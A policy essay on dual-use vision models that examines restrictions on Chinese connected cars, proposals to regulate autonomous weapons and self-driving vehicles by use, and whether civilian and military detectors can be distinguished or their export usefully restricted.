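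Keeping foreigners away from local roads makes it harder for them to build a good car for those roads, but it doesn't stop them from building a capable vision model at home. NVIDIA has published driving data from many countries, and anyone can watch dashcam videos online.

### What has happened and what might happen

Some of these dangers have already occurred. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private and sometimes embarrassing recordings from customers' cars, so people at a carmaker can abuse the footage. The bureau also cites a case in which security researchers installed their own software on one manufacturer's communications system, unlocked features including acceleration, and accessed private data. The researchers needed access to a chip in the car, so this is weak evidence about what someone could do from another continent.

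A 2025 test in Norway found a risk closer to the one that motivated the American rule. Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, examined an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that the company had remote access to the bus, including its battery and power controls, for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. But the cameras had no internet connection, and Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused its access.

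None of these incidents involved a government ordering a carmaker to spy on drivers or disable their vehicles. The bureau says China has planted malicious software in American infrastructure networks, which is evidence of hostile intent but not evidence about cars. It admits many of the risks are "forward-looking". One critic told the bureau that the threats were hypothetical and that Chinese companies had good reason to avoid starting a conflict. The bureau replied that the strategic benefit might sometimes outweigh the harm.

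The critic is probably right about ordinary times, when a carmaker caught sabotaging its customers would lose its export business, but during a war a government might care much less about car sales. A single update could also affect hundreds of thousands of cars at once, whereas ordinary faults tend to appear a few at a time. Guarding against a disaster of that size is reasonable, but the cost of doing so matters.

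### Protection from what?

The bill's sponsors are open about their economic motives. Moolenaar's statement discusses American manufacturing before national security, and Slotkin called the matter one of "both economic and national security". She, Moolenaar and Dingell represent Michigan, the centre of the American car industry. General Motors praised the bill, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno's *Moreno, Slotkin Win Broad Support to Defend American Auto Industry* (2026).

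The security argument can be true even if the motives behind it are mixed. A better test is whether each restriction would still make sense if Chinese cars were expensive and unpopular. The bans on Chinese driving software and on connectivity software easily pass. A ban on a Chinese-built car with American software is harder to defend. It could still protect against tampering in the factory, but inspections and control of the final installation might do that at a lower cost.

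Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that Chinese brands reached 14.6 per cent of European sales in September 2026, and thinks a ban would also shield American carmakers from some of the world's strongest competition. Car buyers would pay for that protection. The Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the Senate version of the ban would cost businesses.

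The effect on safety is harder to estimate. If Chinese companies put good driver assistance into cheap cars sooner than their competitors, keeping those cars out could mean more crashes. That depends on how well the systems work on American roads and whether drivers pay attention while using them. Many buyers would get some driver assistance from another brand anyway, so they would lose only the difference in safety between the two systems.

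Governments can also allow foreign cars under certain conditions instead of banning them. China lets Tesla sell cars if it keeps sensitive data in the country, and the US government gave Volvo permission to sell cars despite its Chinese owner. Local storage protects data better than it protects against harmful updates, because a carmaker must keep updating its software to fix faults. An independent company could check each update before cars receive it, but it might miss a well-hidden change in a large neural network. That risk makes a ban easier to justify for a fully automated driving system than for a car whose driver can still take over the steering and brakes.

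## The case for regulating weapons and vehicles instead of models

The American rule on Chinese cars depends on who wrote the driving software. A government can instead regulate how the finished car drives and how an army uses a finished weapon. People who favour this approach would not regulate the vision models themselves. The same detector can count zebras, stop a lorry or guide a missile, and the harm depends on what someone connects it to and where they use it.

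Arms control often restricts weapons without restricting the technology behind them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) distinguishes treaties that try to keep a technology from spreading, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from bans on a weapon that leave the underlying technology available, such as those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a close parallel to what supporters want for vision models. It forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently, but surgeons still operate with lasers and many driverless cars use them to measure distances.

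### A two-part proposal for weapons

The Red Cross and many states want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes banning weapons that target people directly, and also weapons whose behaviour nobody can adequately understand, predict or explain. The paper is particularly worried about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after someone has activated it. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on:

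- the types of target they attack;
- how long they operate, over how large an area and on what scale;
- the places where they operate, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- their independence from people, who must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

The case for these limits is that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot tell in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The weapon fires when its sensors pick up something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. But the laws of war require commanders to spare civilians, weigh the likely civilian harm and take precautions. Commanders must therefore judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, according to the ICRC, but nobody can do that for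 a weapon that roams a whole province for a week.

A better vision model would solve only part of this problem. A warship is a military target by its nature, and a model can learn to recognise one. A farm lorry becomes a target if it carries shells and may stop being one after the driver unloads them, though it looks much the same from above. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or trying to surrender.

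Soldiers get these judgements wrong too, and a machine might sometimes make fewer mistakes. If so, a complete ban on weapons that target people could lead to some avoidable deaths. The ICRC replies that, as it reads existing law, a human being must decide whether an attack is lawful and answer for the decision, however accurate the machine is. That is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but it may not rule out every weapon that targets people, such as one guarding a fenced minefield that no civilian can enter.

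The proposal covers autonomous weapons whether or not they contain a vision model, so it doesn't depend on technology that will soon be out of date. The ICRC's definition includes landmines because they go off without anyone choosing the victim. But it excludes many military uses of computer vision, such as software that recommends targets to a commander. Like the United Nations version, it also excludes drones that only follow a target their operator chose.

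Many armed forces already observe roughly these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and supervised by an operator who can intervene. The ICRC wants binding rules because it sees armed forces relaxing these practices.

### The United Nations talks in 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had roughly a two-part structure. It prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, states were to restrict the targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and to stop real-time machine learning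 from significantly changing a weapon's mission.

The draft's prohibitions mostly restated existing law, and it had no separate ban on weapons that target people. The text became weaker before the group adopted it in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Austria still thought the text was a solid basis for a treaty. Russia said that existing law was enough, that these weapons had large advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

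By then, more than 70 states had said the group's work was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections.

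On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until it has been drafted. Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it should only regulate, so the two-part idea remains. The Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

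The CCW is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons before the end of 2028, and any one party could still block it then. The 98 states could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the 1997 mine ban did without the United States, Russia or China, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it works, so a voluntary agreement that the major military powers follow might achieve more than a binding treaty they ignore.

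### How autonomous is a weapon?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon. In October 2026, they argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of degree, so the debate starts from the wrong question when people want a yes-or-no answer about whether a weapon is autonomous. Weapons vary in how much discretion they have in selecting and attacking targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it.

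Horowitz and Kahn point out that the Pentagon has had weapons with some autonomy since the 1980s, when it fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun system, both of which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Many autonomous weapons use computer vision or older kinds of AI rather than large language models, because a weapon's own computer needs software built for a narrow task. People may use the term "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that flies without satellite navigation to a robot that decides by itself whom to kill. Horowitz and Kahn think this confusion contributed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the two sides defined the weapons differently.

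Where and how long a weapon searches can matter more than which model it uses. Suppose a detector mistakes one civilian lorry in 2,000 for a missile launcher. A weapon that searches a closed military area for ten minutes and sees two lorries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that mistake. If the same weapon spends a day above a motorway and sees 10,000 lorries, it will make the mistake about five times. A rule about the model would treat both missions alike because the weights are identical, but a limit on time and area could allow the first and prohibit the second.

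The United States already regulates autonomous weapons in roughly this way. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions.

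Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the Pentagon's judgement. The directive is departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of more detailed rules, which Horowitz and Kahn cite as an example of misunderstanding in Washington.

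Autonomy comes in degrees, but countries can still limit it, as they limit driving speed. The harder problem is that graduated rules tend to fail in war. According to Lamberth and Scharre, armies have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and attempts to confine indiscriminate weapons to military targets have gone badly. In August 1940, for example, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown about bombing cities. A rule allowing autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians could collapse in the same way after one navigation error. A ban on using them to target people would be much simpler, but compliance would be hard to check.

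### Checking limits on software

Two drones can look identical when one of them recognises only radar stations and the other also recognises people. Lamberth and Scharre suggest three ways to verify limits on military AI: intrusive inspections, rules about physical features or behaviour that outsiders can observe, and restrictions on computing hardware. These would work better for some limits on autonomous weapons than for others:

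| Limit | What an outsider could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets, including a ban on targeting people | The model and its training data, during an inspection | The army can install another model afterwards |
| Time and area of operation | Battery or fuel capacity and range | Hardware shows only the longest possible mission |
| Human supervision | Radio links and operators' stations | A link doesn't prove that anyone uses it |
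| Size of the weapon | Weight, dimensions and explosive load | Size says little about what the weapon attacks |
| Computing power for training | Chip sales and data centres | Small detectors need very little |

Outsiders can check physical limits most reliably. A drone with a 20-minute battery cannot search for targets all day, whatever software its owner installs. But the limits that matter most to the Red Cross are largely software settings. Inspection is also risky for the country that allows it. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say the transparency that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses the rival can exploit. An army therefore has reason not to show an enemy how its weapons recognise targets.

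The treaties banning mines and cluster munitions have succeeded without formal inspections, requiring only that states be open about destroying their stocks. But witnesses can count mines and watch them being blown up, whereas they can't confirm that a deleted model file was the only copy.

If countries can't check on each other, they may break the rules because they expect their enemies to. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Blinding lasers fit that description, but weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links are especially valuable, so a ban on all of them looks unlikely. Narrower limits, defined as far as possible by range,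 endurance and explosive load, have a better chance.

### Cheaper wars and closed laboratories

Even an autonomous weapon that obeyed every rule about targets could make war more common. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that a government faces political opposition to starting a war partly because its own soldiers die. When machines replace soldiers, that opposition weakens, and a strong country may attack a weak one without much protest at home. Between equally strong countries, small clashes become easier to start, and some may grow into larger wars.

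They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons won't kill more civilians than human soldiers do. The effect on politics would remain, and worsen as the weapons improved, because a more capable machine can replace more soldiers. A weaker country that cannot kill the attacker's troops might turn to terrorism instead. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and legislators would also find it harder to learn about war crimes.

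This argument about incentives is plausible, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not measure how much autonomy raises the number of wars. Missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking many soldiers, so autonomy might add little. The weapons also make defence cheaper, which may make countries less tempting to invade. If the argument is correct, controlling access to models would do little to restrain the countries that most worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues, since major powers can build their own. The researchers recommend requiring a significant human presence in combat and detailed public reports on what the weapons can do and where armies deploy them.

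Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear that once armies depend on machine learning, governments may restrict exports, censor papers and monitor scientists to protect an advantage. They call hardware and software restrictions futile for stopping proliferation, and advise governments to regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets before general AI models and civilian hardware. Including datasets goes slightly beyond regulating only finished weapons, but it is sensible because a large set of labelled military images has few civilian uses and ordinary vision researchers would hardly notice the rule. They also warn that a "human in the loop" may only press a button with little idea of what the machine is doing, so a law that merely requires human approval would be easy to satisfy.

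### Judging a car by its driving

Car regulators have an easier job, because cars drive on public roads and their makers want to keep selling them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, regulates the finished vehicle, based on whether it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must write safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not require a licence for a pedestrian detector, and a company could use a model with public or secret weights, or no camera at all, as long as the car passes.

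Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called an "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company, demand changes or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information from them is a crime. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally not guilty of offences such as speeding. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027 and to permit pilot passenger services before then.

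Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. The manufacturer has a financial reason to choose a good vision model because it may have to pay for accidents caused by a bad one. Policies can also exclude an owner's own injuries if the owner made forbidden changes to the software, which discourages people from installing a downloaded model in an approved car.

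The main difficulty is that deaths are too rare to test for quickly. If a car causes $r$ deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is about $e^{-rn}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $r$, a regulator needs that chance to be no more than 0.05, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Britain has about one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles, so a company's cars would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show a lower death rate. Waymo's fleet had driven a little over 200 million miles by 2026. The British standard is also stricter than the average driving record, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers.

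A regulator can study simulations and minor crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones, but both give only indirect evidence about deaths. A large software update also makes some of the old evidence less relevant. Approving a vehicle based on its behaviour therefore works only if someone keeps monitoring it after it is sold, which is why the British Act provides for continued monitoring and for inspectors who investigate incidents.

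The success of product rules for cars is weak evidence that such rules would work for weapons. An army has no insurer, and the state that approves its weapons is usually the state that uses them. Most of an army's mistakes happen abroad, where the victims can rarely sue.

### Exemptions, armed groups and late rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates many AI systems according to their use, but it exempts systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells the same detector to hospitals and armies has to follow the Act only for its sales to hospitals. One reason for the exemption, according to the Act's preamble, is that international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. That would be more convincing if there were a treaty on autonomous weapons. Exempt weapons are still subject to the existing law on war and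 to national rules. The Act also leaves the detailed requirements for driving systems mostly to Europe's separate vehicle-approval law.

Armed groups cannot join a treaty between states, but the laws of war still bind them, and courts can try their members for war crimes. Some groups also care about their reputation. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call offers groups that cannot sign the mine ban a written promise not to use anti-personnel mines, and dozens have signed it. A group that wants to terrorise civilians won't sign anything, so for such groups a rule on use is mainly a basis for punishing people afterwards.

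Critics also object that a rule on use comes too late, because by the time an army breaks it, the model, the drone and the people who can combine them are already in place. Supporters can reply that a weapons treaty can apply before an attack. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would also bar states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The ICRC argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon, and cites blinding lasers and the exploding bullets that states renounced in 1868. But those bans covered recognisable weapons, and a general object detector is not a weapon until someone installs it in one. A ban on transferring weapons would therefore not stop anyone from sending the detector abroad.

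Export controls could help to close that gap. In his SIPRI paper, Brockmann suggests especially strict treatment for exports meant for fully autonomous weapons. If governments did this, a treaty banning particular weapons would give officials a list of uses to refuse. An exporter could still sell a street-scene detector to a carmaker without a licence, but would need one if the buyer intended to put the same detector into a banned weapon, and officials should refuse to grant it.

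This would let a rule about weapons affect the supply of models without putting every detector on a control list. Friendly governments could agree on a list now, since the CCW talks may take until 2028 or fail. The exporter would still have to know what the buyer was planning, and governments that rejected the ban would have no reason to refuse the licence. Public detectors would stay exempt.

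## Can civilian and military vision models be told apart?

A government can ban a weapon because of what it does without classifying the model inside it, but most other ways of restricting access require someone to classify the model. An official who may license driving models but not targeting models must be able to tell them apart, and so must a developer who sells to carmakers but not to armies.

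The export tests "specially designed" and "required" are legal attempts to separate civilian models from military ones. How well anyone can apply them depends on how much the models differ.

### What driving engineers think

For *Vision or Threat* (2022), Schwartz, Guntrum and Reuter interviewed 25 developers and researchers in autonomous driving, all but one living in Germany, between July and December 2020. They asked whether civilian work on driverless cars could end up in military systems, which parts might transfer, and how much the interviewees had thought about this possibility.

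All but one of the interviewees named at least one technology that might transfer. Twelve named sensors and 11 named environmental perception, compared with five for algorithms and three for AI. The top two answers overlap because perception software processes sensor data.

Perception ranked so high because any machine that moves by itself has to identify what is around it, whether on a road, at sea or in the air. One interviewee thought it made little difference whether an AI learned to recognise flowers or faces. Route planning seemed harder to transfer because it relies on detailed maps and intact roads, which a war zone may not have. Estimates of how long a transfer would take ranged from several months to ten years.

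Fifteen of the interviewees had thought about dual use in general, but seven of them had given it little or no thought in their own work. Many worked on one small part of a complicated car and found it hard to imagine where else it might be used. Fourteen said their employer had compliance guidelines, while nine didn't know whether theirs had any. The guidelines did not seem to make people more aware of dual use.

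The sample is small and unrepresentative. Schwartz and colleagues approached 72 people to get 25 interviews, and only one interviewee reported working with the German military, so most were guessing about what armies need. The interviews also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the general vision models of the past two years. The study is therefore better evidence about engineers' awareness of military uses than about which civilian technology transfers to them. That awareness matters for export controls because exporters usually have to notice for themselves that a product might need a licence.

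### How the two kinds of model differ

Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, used one collection of images made for driver assistance and another made for recognising military vehicles. The two collections give a good idea of what each kind of model has to learn:

| | Driving detector | Target-recognition model |
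|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | From a vehicle on the road | From the ground or the air, often far away |
| Object classes | 15 in the driver-assistance collection, including cars, pedestrians and street signs | Eight types of military vehicle in the other collection |
| Distance | Mostly up to a few hundred metres | 1 to 5 kilometres in the military collection |
| Worst error | Missing a pedestrian | Reporting a civilian as a target |
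| Hardware | Car cameras, often with radar or lidar, and a computer in the car | Military cameras, or a drone with strict limits on weight and power |

With the same lens, a lorry 5 kilometres away looks one-fiftieth as wide and as tall as one 100 metres away, so it covers about 1/2,500 as many pixels. A military user can compensate with a long-range camera, which is easier for an official to recognise than a change in the model's weights.

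The difference in error tolerance between civilian and military uses may not appear in the weights. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and its user decides how high the score must be before the machine acts. A carmaker and an arms manufacturer can therefore use the same weights with different thresholds.

The object classes a model is trained to recognise are more useful evidence of its purpose. *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025) gives a harmless example involving ordinary cars. A general detector named a car's make correctly about 2 per cent of the time, and about 93 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on labelled pictures. The labels that gave the model this ability also made the purpose of the training obvious.

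### Civilian models on military pictures

There would be little point in separating civilian and military vision models if civilian detectors already worked well on military targets. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, carried out for a group of European defence companies and research institutes. They took public detectors, including the YOLO11 family, that were trained on civilian pictures and ran them on 3,316 video frames showing people, civilian cars and military vehicles. The frames were available only to the project's partners.

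The detectors only had to report "person" or "vehicle", not say which vehicles were tanks. Even so, the best scored just under 30 per cent on a standard measure that combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its reports are right. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector scored above 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

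The scores somewhat exaggerate the failure. Some detections scored lower because the model's box around a tank left out the gun barrel, which might not matter to a soldier. Liezenga and colleagues also say that "reasonable performance" in military use is still an open question and depends heavily on the context. Their project collects military images, so its partners have an interest in finding that such images are valuable, but the low scores do support that conclusion.

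Civilian training data can account for part of the gap. When the researchers trained the models further on civilian drone pictures of Chinese cities, the models' scores rose on aerial footage and fell on ground footage. A company that monitors traffic by drone would want the same training, so an official who treated skill at aerial detection as a sign of military purpose would mistake many civilian firms for military ones.

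The detectors did best on people who appeared large in the picture. Without any extra training, every model scored at least 58 per cent on these, even by the stricter measure. Controls on military training data might slow the development of weapons that recognise distant vehicles, but they would do much less to slow the development of those that target people at short range. It may be impossible to tell from a model's training data whether the model will be used in such short-range weapons.

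### General models and pictures from above

Developers increasingly start from one large general vision model, such as Meta's DINOv3, instead of training a new one for each kind of picture. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a version trained on ordinary web images set new records on several tests with satellite and aerial pictures, although its developers had not retrained it on such pictures. They kept its weights fixed and used its numerical summaries of the images for each task.

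Meta also trained a version on satellite images. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) compares it with the web version at sorting overhead scenes into types. On one standard dataset, the web version scored 10.6 percentage points higher in one test and 25.4 higher in another, even after the researchers chose the settings that best suited the satellite version. The satellite version is better at estimating tree height.

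Specialised training still helps with some jobs. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), which compared models on 19 image datasets, found that none was best at everything. Models trained on ordinary photographs excelled on detailed overhead pictures, but specialised models did better on multispectral images, which record several bands of light and are useful in agriculture and disaster response. In *Earth AI* (2025), Google reports that its model trained on overhead images beat general ones, including DINOv3's predecessor, after the researchers had fine-tuned them all.

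None of these tests used military targets, and sorting fields from car parks is much easier than finding a hidden vehicle. But the results make it hard to classify a model by the images it was first trained on. When American officials wrote their 2020 rule on satellite images, they could describe software for overhead analysis as a distinct product. A general model trained on web photographs can now do much of that work and can also help a car recognise a bus.

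The good results with general models don't contradict the poor ones in the military test. Researchers in the overhead tests used labelled overhead pictures to direct the model to a task, but Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors no military pictures to learn from.

### Where a military purpose becomes visible

Suppose a company downloads a general detector and makes two products from it, one for a lorry manufacturer and one for a guided weapon. An official who followed both from the start would see them separate gradually:

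| Stage | Lorry | Weapon | What the official could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pre-training | Everyday photographs | The same photographs | Nothing, because the weights are identical |
| Fine-tuning | Road scenes with labels such as "cyclist" | Military scenes with labels for types of tank | A lot, with access to the pictures and labels |
| Sale | Lorry manufacturer | Arms manufacturer or defence ministry | A lot, unless a middleman hides the buyer |
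| Sensors | Ordinary road cameras | Long-range or thermal cameras | Something, though rescue services use these too |
| Installation | Output goes to the brakes | Output guides the weapon | Almost everything |

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) makes a similar comparison for large general AI models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared, rates outsiders' ability to tell civilian from military use as very low for algorithms, low for data, medium for software and high for hardware. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they agree with the example of the lorry and the weapon. Hickey also notes that fine-tuning data reveal more about a developer's intentions than pre-training data, which are usually far larger and more general.

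Fine-tuning is therefore the earliest stage at which an official could expect good evidence. The official would need to see the training pictures, because a developer can easily rename the label "tank" as "class 4". Without the training records, an official could test whether the model recognises pictures of tanks, but the test would not show why it was trained to do so.

Vision-language models could make even this evidence less useful. A user can ask such a model in words to find an object, without fine-tuning or new labels, so a military purpose may appear only in the request. The supplier could see that request only if it ran the model as a remote service. Ranasinghe and colleagues, including two researchers from a US Army laboratory, write that these models can recognise objects they were not specially trained on but struggle to locate them precisely. The team tested models from 2024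 and earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Hickey argues that self-driving systems are less open to misuse than general models because they are limited to one domain. This is reassuring about many dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, but less so about weapons that use vision, because driving systems are good at finding people and vehicles.

### Distinguishability in arms control

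Hickey builds on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about why governments limit some dual-use technologies and not others. The theory has two main variables. Distinguishability is how easily other countries can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. Integration is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and civilian economy.

When uses are hard to distinguish, each country needs more inspections to be sure that the other isn't cheating. When a technology is highly integrated, inspectors who come to check one thing can learn many other secrets. The worst case is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, because countries need intrusive inspections but have strong reasons to refuse them. The history of arms control gives examples of each combination:

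| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships in the 1920s: naval powers agreed limits without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: many countries accepted inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: talks failed |

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the fermenter as an example of the worst case. It can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley sees a similar problem with the large computing clusters that train AI. The same cluster may serve commercial products and military programmes, and an inspector checking its use could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

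Vision models closely fit the theory's worst case. The weights of a general detector don't show whether it will be used in a car or a missile, and countries use such detectors in phones, hospitals, factories and armies. A carmaker would be very reluctant to show a foreign inspector its driving model and the road video used to train it. On this theory, a treaty limiting vision models themselves would have very poor prospects.

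The theory, however, is about governments that distrust each other, and it applies less to a government that regulates its own companies. A licensing official can demand a domestic company's training records and contracts and punish it for lying, and the company can comply without showing its secrets to an enemy. A distinction may therefore work in a national export law even if it is useless in a treaty.

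Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on general models. An AI company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument also holds for small vision models that OpenAI doesn't sell, because it is easier to recognise a missile than to tell what a model file is for.

### When one model serves both uses

A government can treat a general model used in both cars and weapons as civilian until someone adapts it for a weapon. Or it can treat the model as military from the start, but then every carmaker that uses it faces the same controls as an arms manufacturer.

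Another possibility, which *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes, is for institutions to commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding, and to disclosing military funding. One reason for separation is that, under a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre that trains both driving models and military drone models.

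Separating civilian and military teams would let officials and the public check, for example, who paid for a project and who worked on it. It would not make the models different, because an army's team could start with a copy of the same public weights. A large company might satisfy the rule by moving its military work to another building. Separation would also cost money, because the teams would have to duplicate some work.

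### Where a line is possible

The best place to draw a line between civilian and military use in the model itself is at fine-tuning on labelled pictures of military equipment. A model that distinguishes types of tank has few civilian users apart from researchers and journalists, whom officials could exempt. A rule that applied before fine-tuning would have to cover general methods and weights that everybody uses.

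Civilian and military models both need to recognise people, lorries and boats, so recognising them doesn't show which kind a model is. Officials have to look instead at who the customer is, which sensors the model works with and what it is installed in. The installation gives the clearest evidence, but by the time there is one to inspect, the weapon's maker already has the model.

Even a correct classification may become outdated. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technologies for managing disasters, argues that dual use should include how capabilities move between settings, as well as a fixed property of each technology. For example, a system that maps floods may later support border surveillance. An official who approved its export for flood relief would have been right at the time, but would have a say over the later use only if a condition in the licence provided for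 it.

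## Would restricting access deny anyone the capability?

Even if an official correctly identifies a military vision model and refuses to license it, the refusal achieves little if the buyer has something equally good a week later. Restrictions on software rarely keep a capability from anyone permanently, so it is more useful to estimate how long they delay each actor and how much they burden everyone else.

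### Measuring the delay

The delay is the time an actor needs to find or build a substitute, less the time it would have needed to obtain the restricted model:

$$\text{delay} = t_{\text{substitute}} - t_{\text{model}}$$

Let $t_{\text{model}}$ be the time the actor would take to get the model if nobody restricted it, and $t_{\text{substitute}}$ the time the quickest alternative takes, whether that means downloading another model, training one or stealing a copy of the restricted one. If $t_{\text{substitute}}$ is less than or equal to $t_{\text{model}}$, the restriction doesn't delay the actor.

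Take an ordinary street-scene detector, which anyone can download in a day, and a detector that a company fine-tuned on private images of military vehicles and could deliver to any customer in four weeks. The times in this table are illustrative:

| Actor | Substitute for the street-scene detector | Delay | Substitute for the military detector | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 1 day | None | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
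| Small state | 1 day | None | 52 weeks | 48 weeks |
| Armed group | 1 day | None | 104 weeks | 100 weeks |

Restricting the street-scene detector delays nobody, because each actor can download a different one. The military detector is harder to replace. The large state already has engineers and military footage, so it only has to label the footage and train a model. The small state has engineers but must collect the footage first, and the armed group must find engineers as well as footage.

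But a substitute only has to be good enough for the actor's purpose. Public detectors already work fairly well on people who appear large in the image, so an armed group that wants to attack people might settle for one. Its delay would then fall from 100 weeks to zero.

Restricting the model causes less delay if the actor is also waiting for other parts of the weapon. Suppose the small state's drones will take 20 weeks to arrive. It would have a working weapon in week 20 with the restricted model and in week 52 with a substitute, so the restriction delays it by 32 weeks. If the large state also needs 20 weeks to get its drones, it can train its own model in that time, and the restriction doesn't delay it.

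Whether an eight-week delay matters depends on how fast the weapons change. The innovation cycle at the front in Ukraine takes months or sometimes weeks, according to the Washington think tank CEPA, so an army eight weeks behind could be a whole cycle behind. But withholding one model delays a rival only once. To stay ahead, the owner has to keep improving the model and withhold each new version too.

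The lag between closed and open-weight language models gives a rough idea of how long people wait for a free substitute. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. A small detector costs much less to train, so the wait for one should be shorter if the training images are available.

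Substitutes also make a restriction harder for a government to defend. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that this difficulty is why the June order against Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. That may be part of the reason, but the company's security commitments could also have given the government what it wanted.

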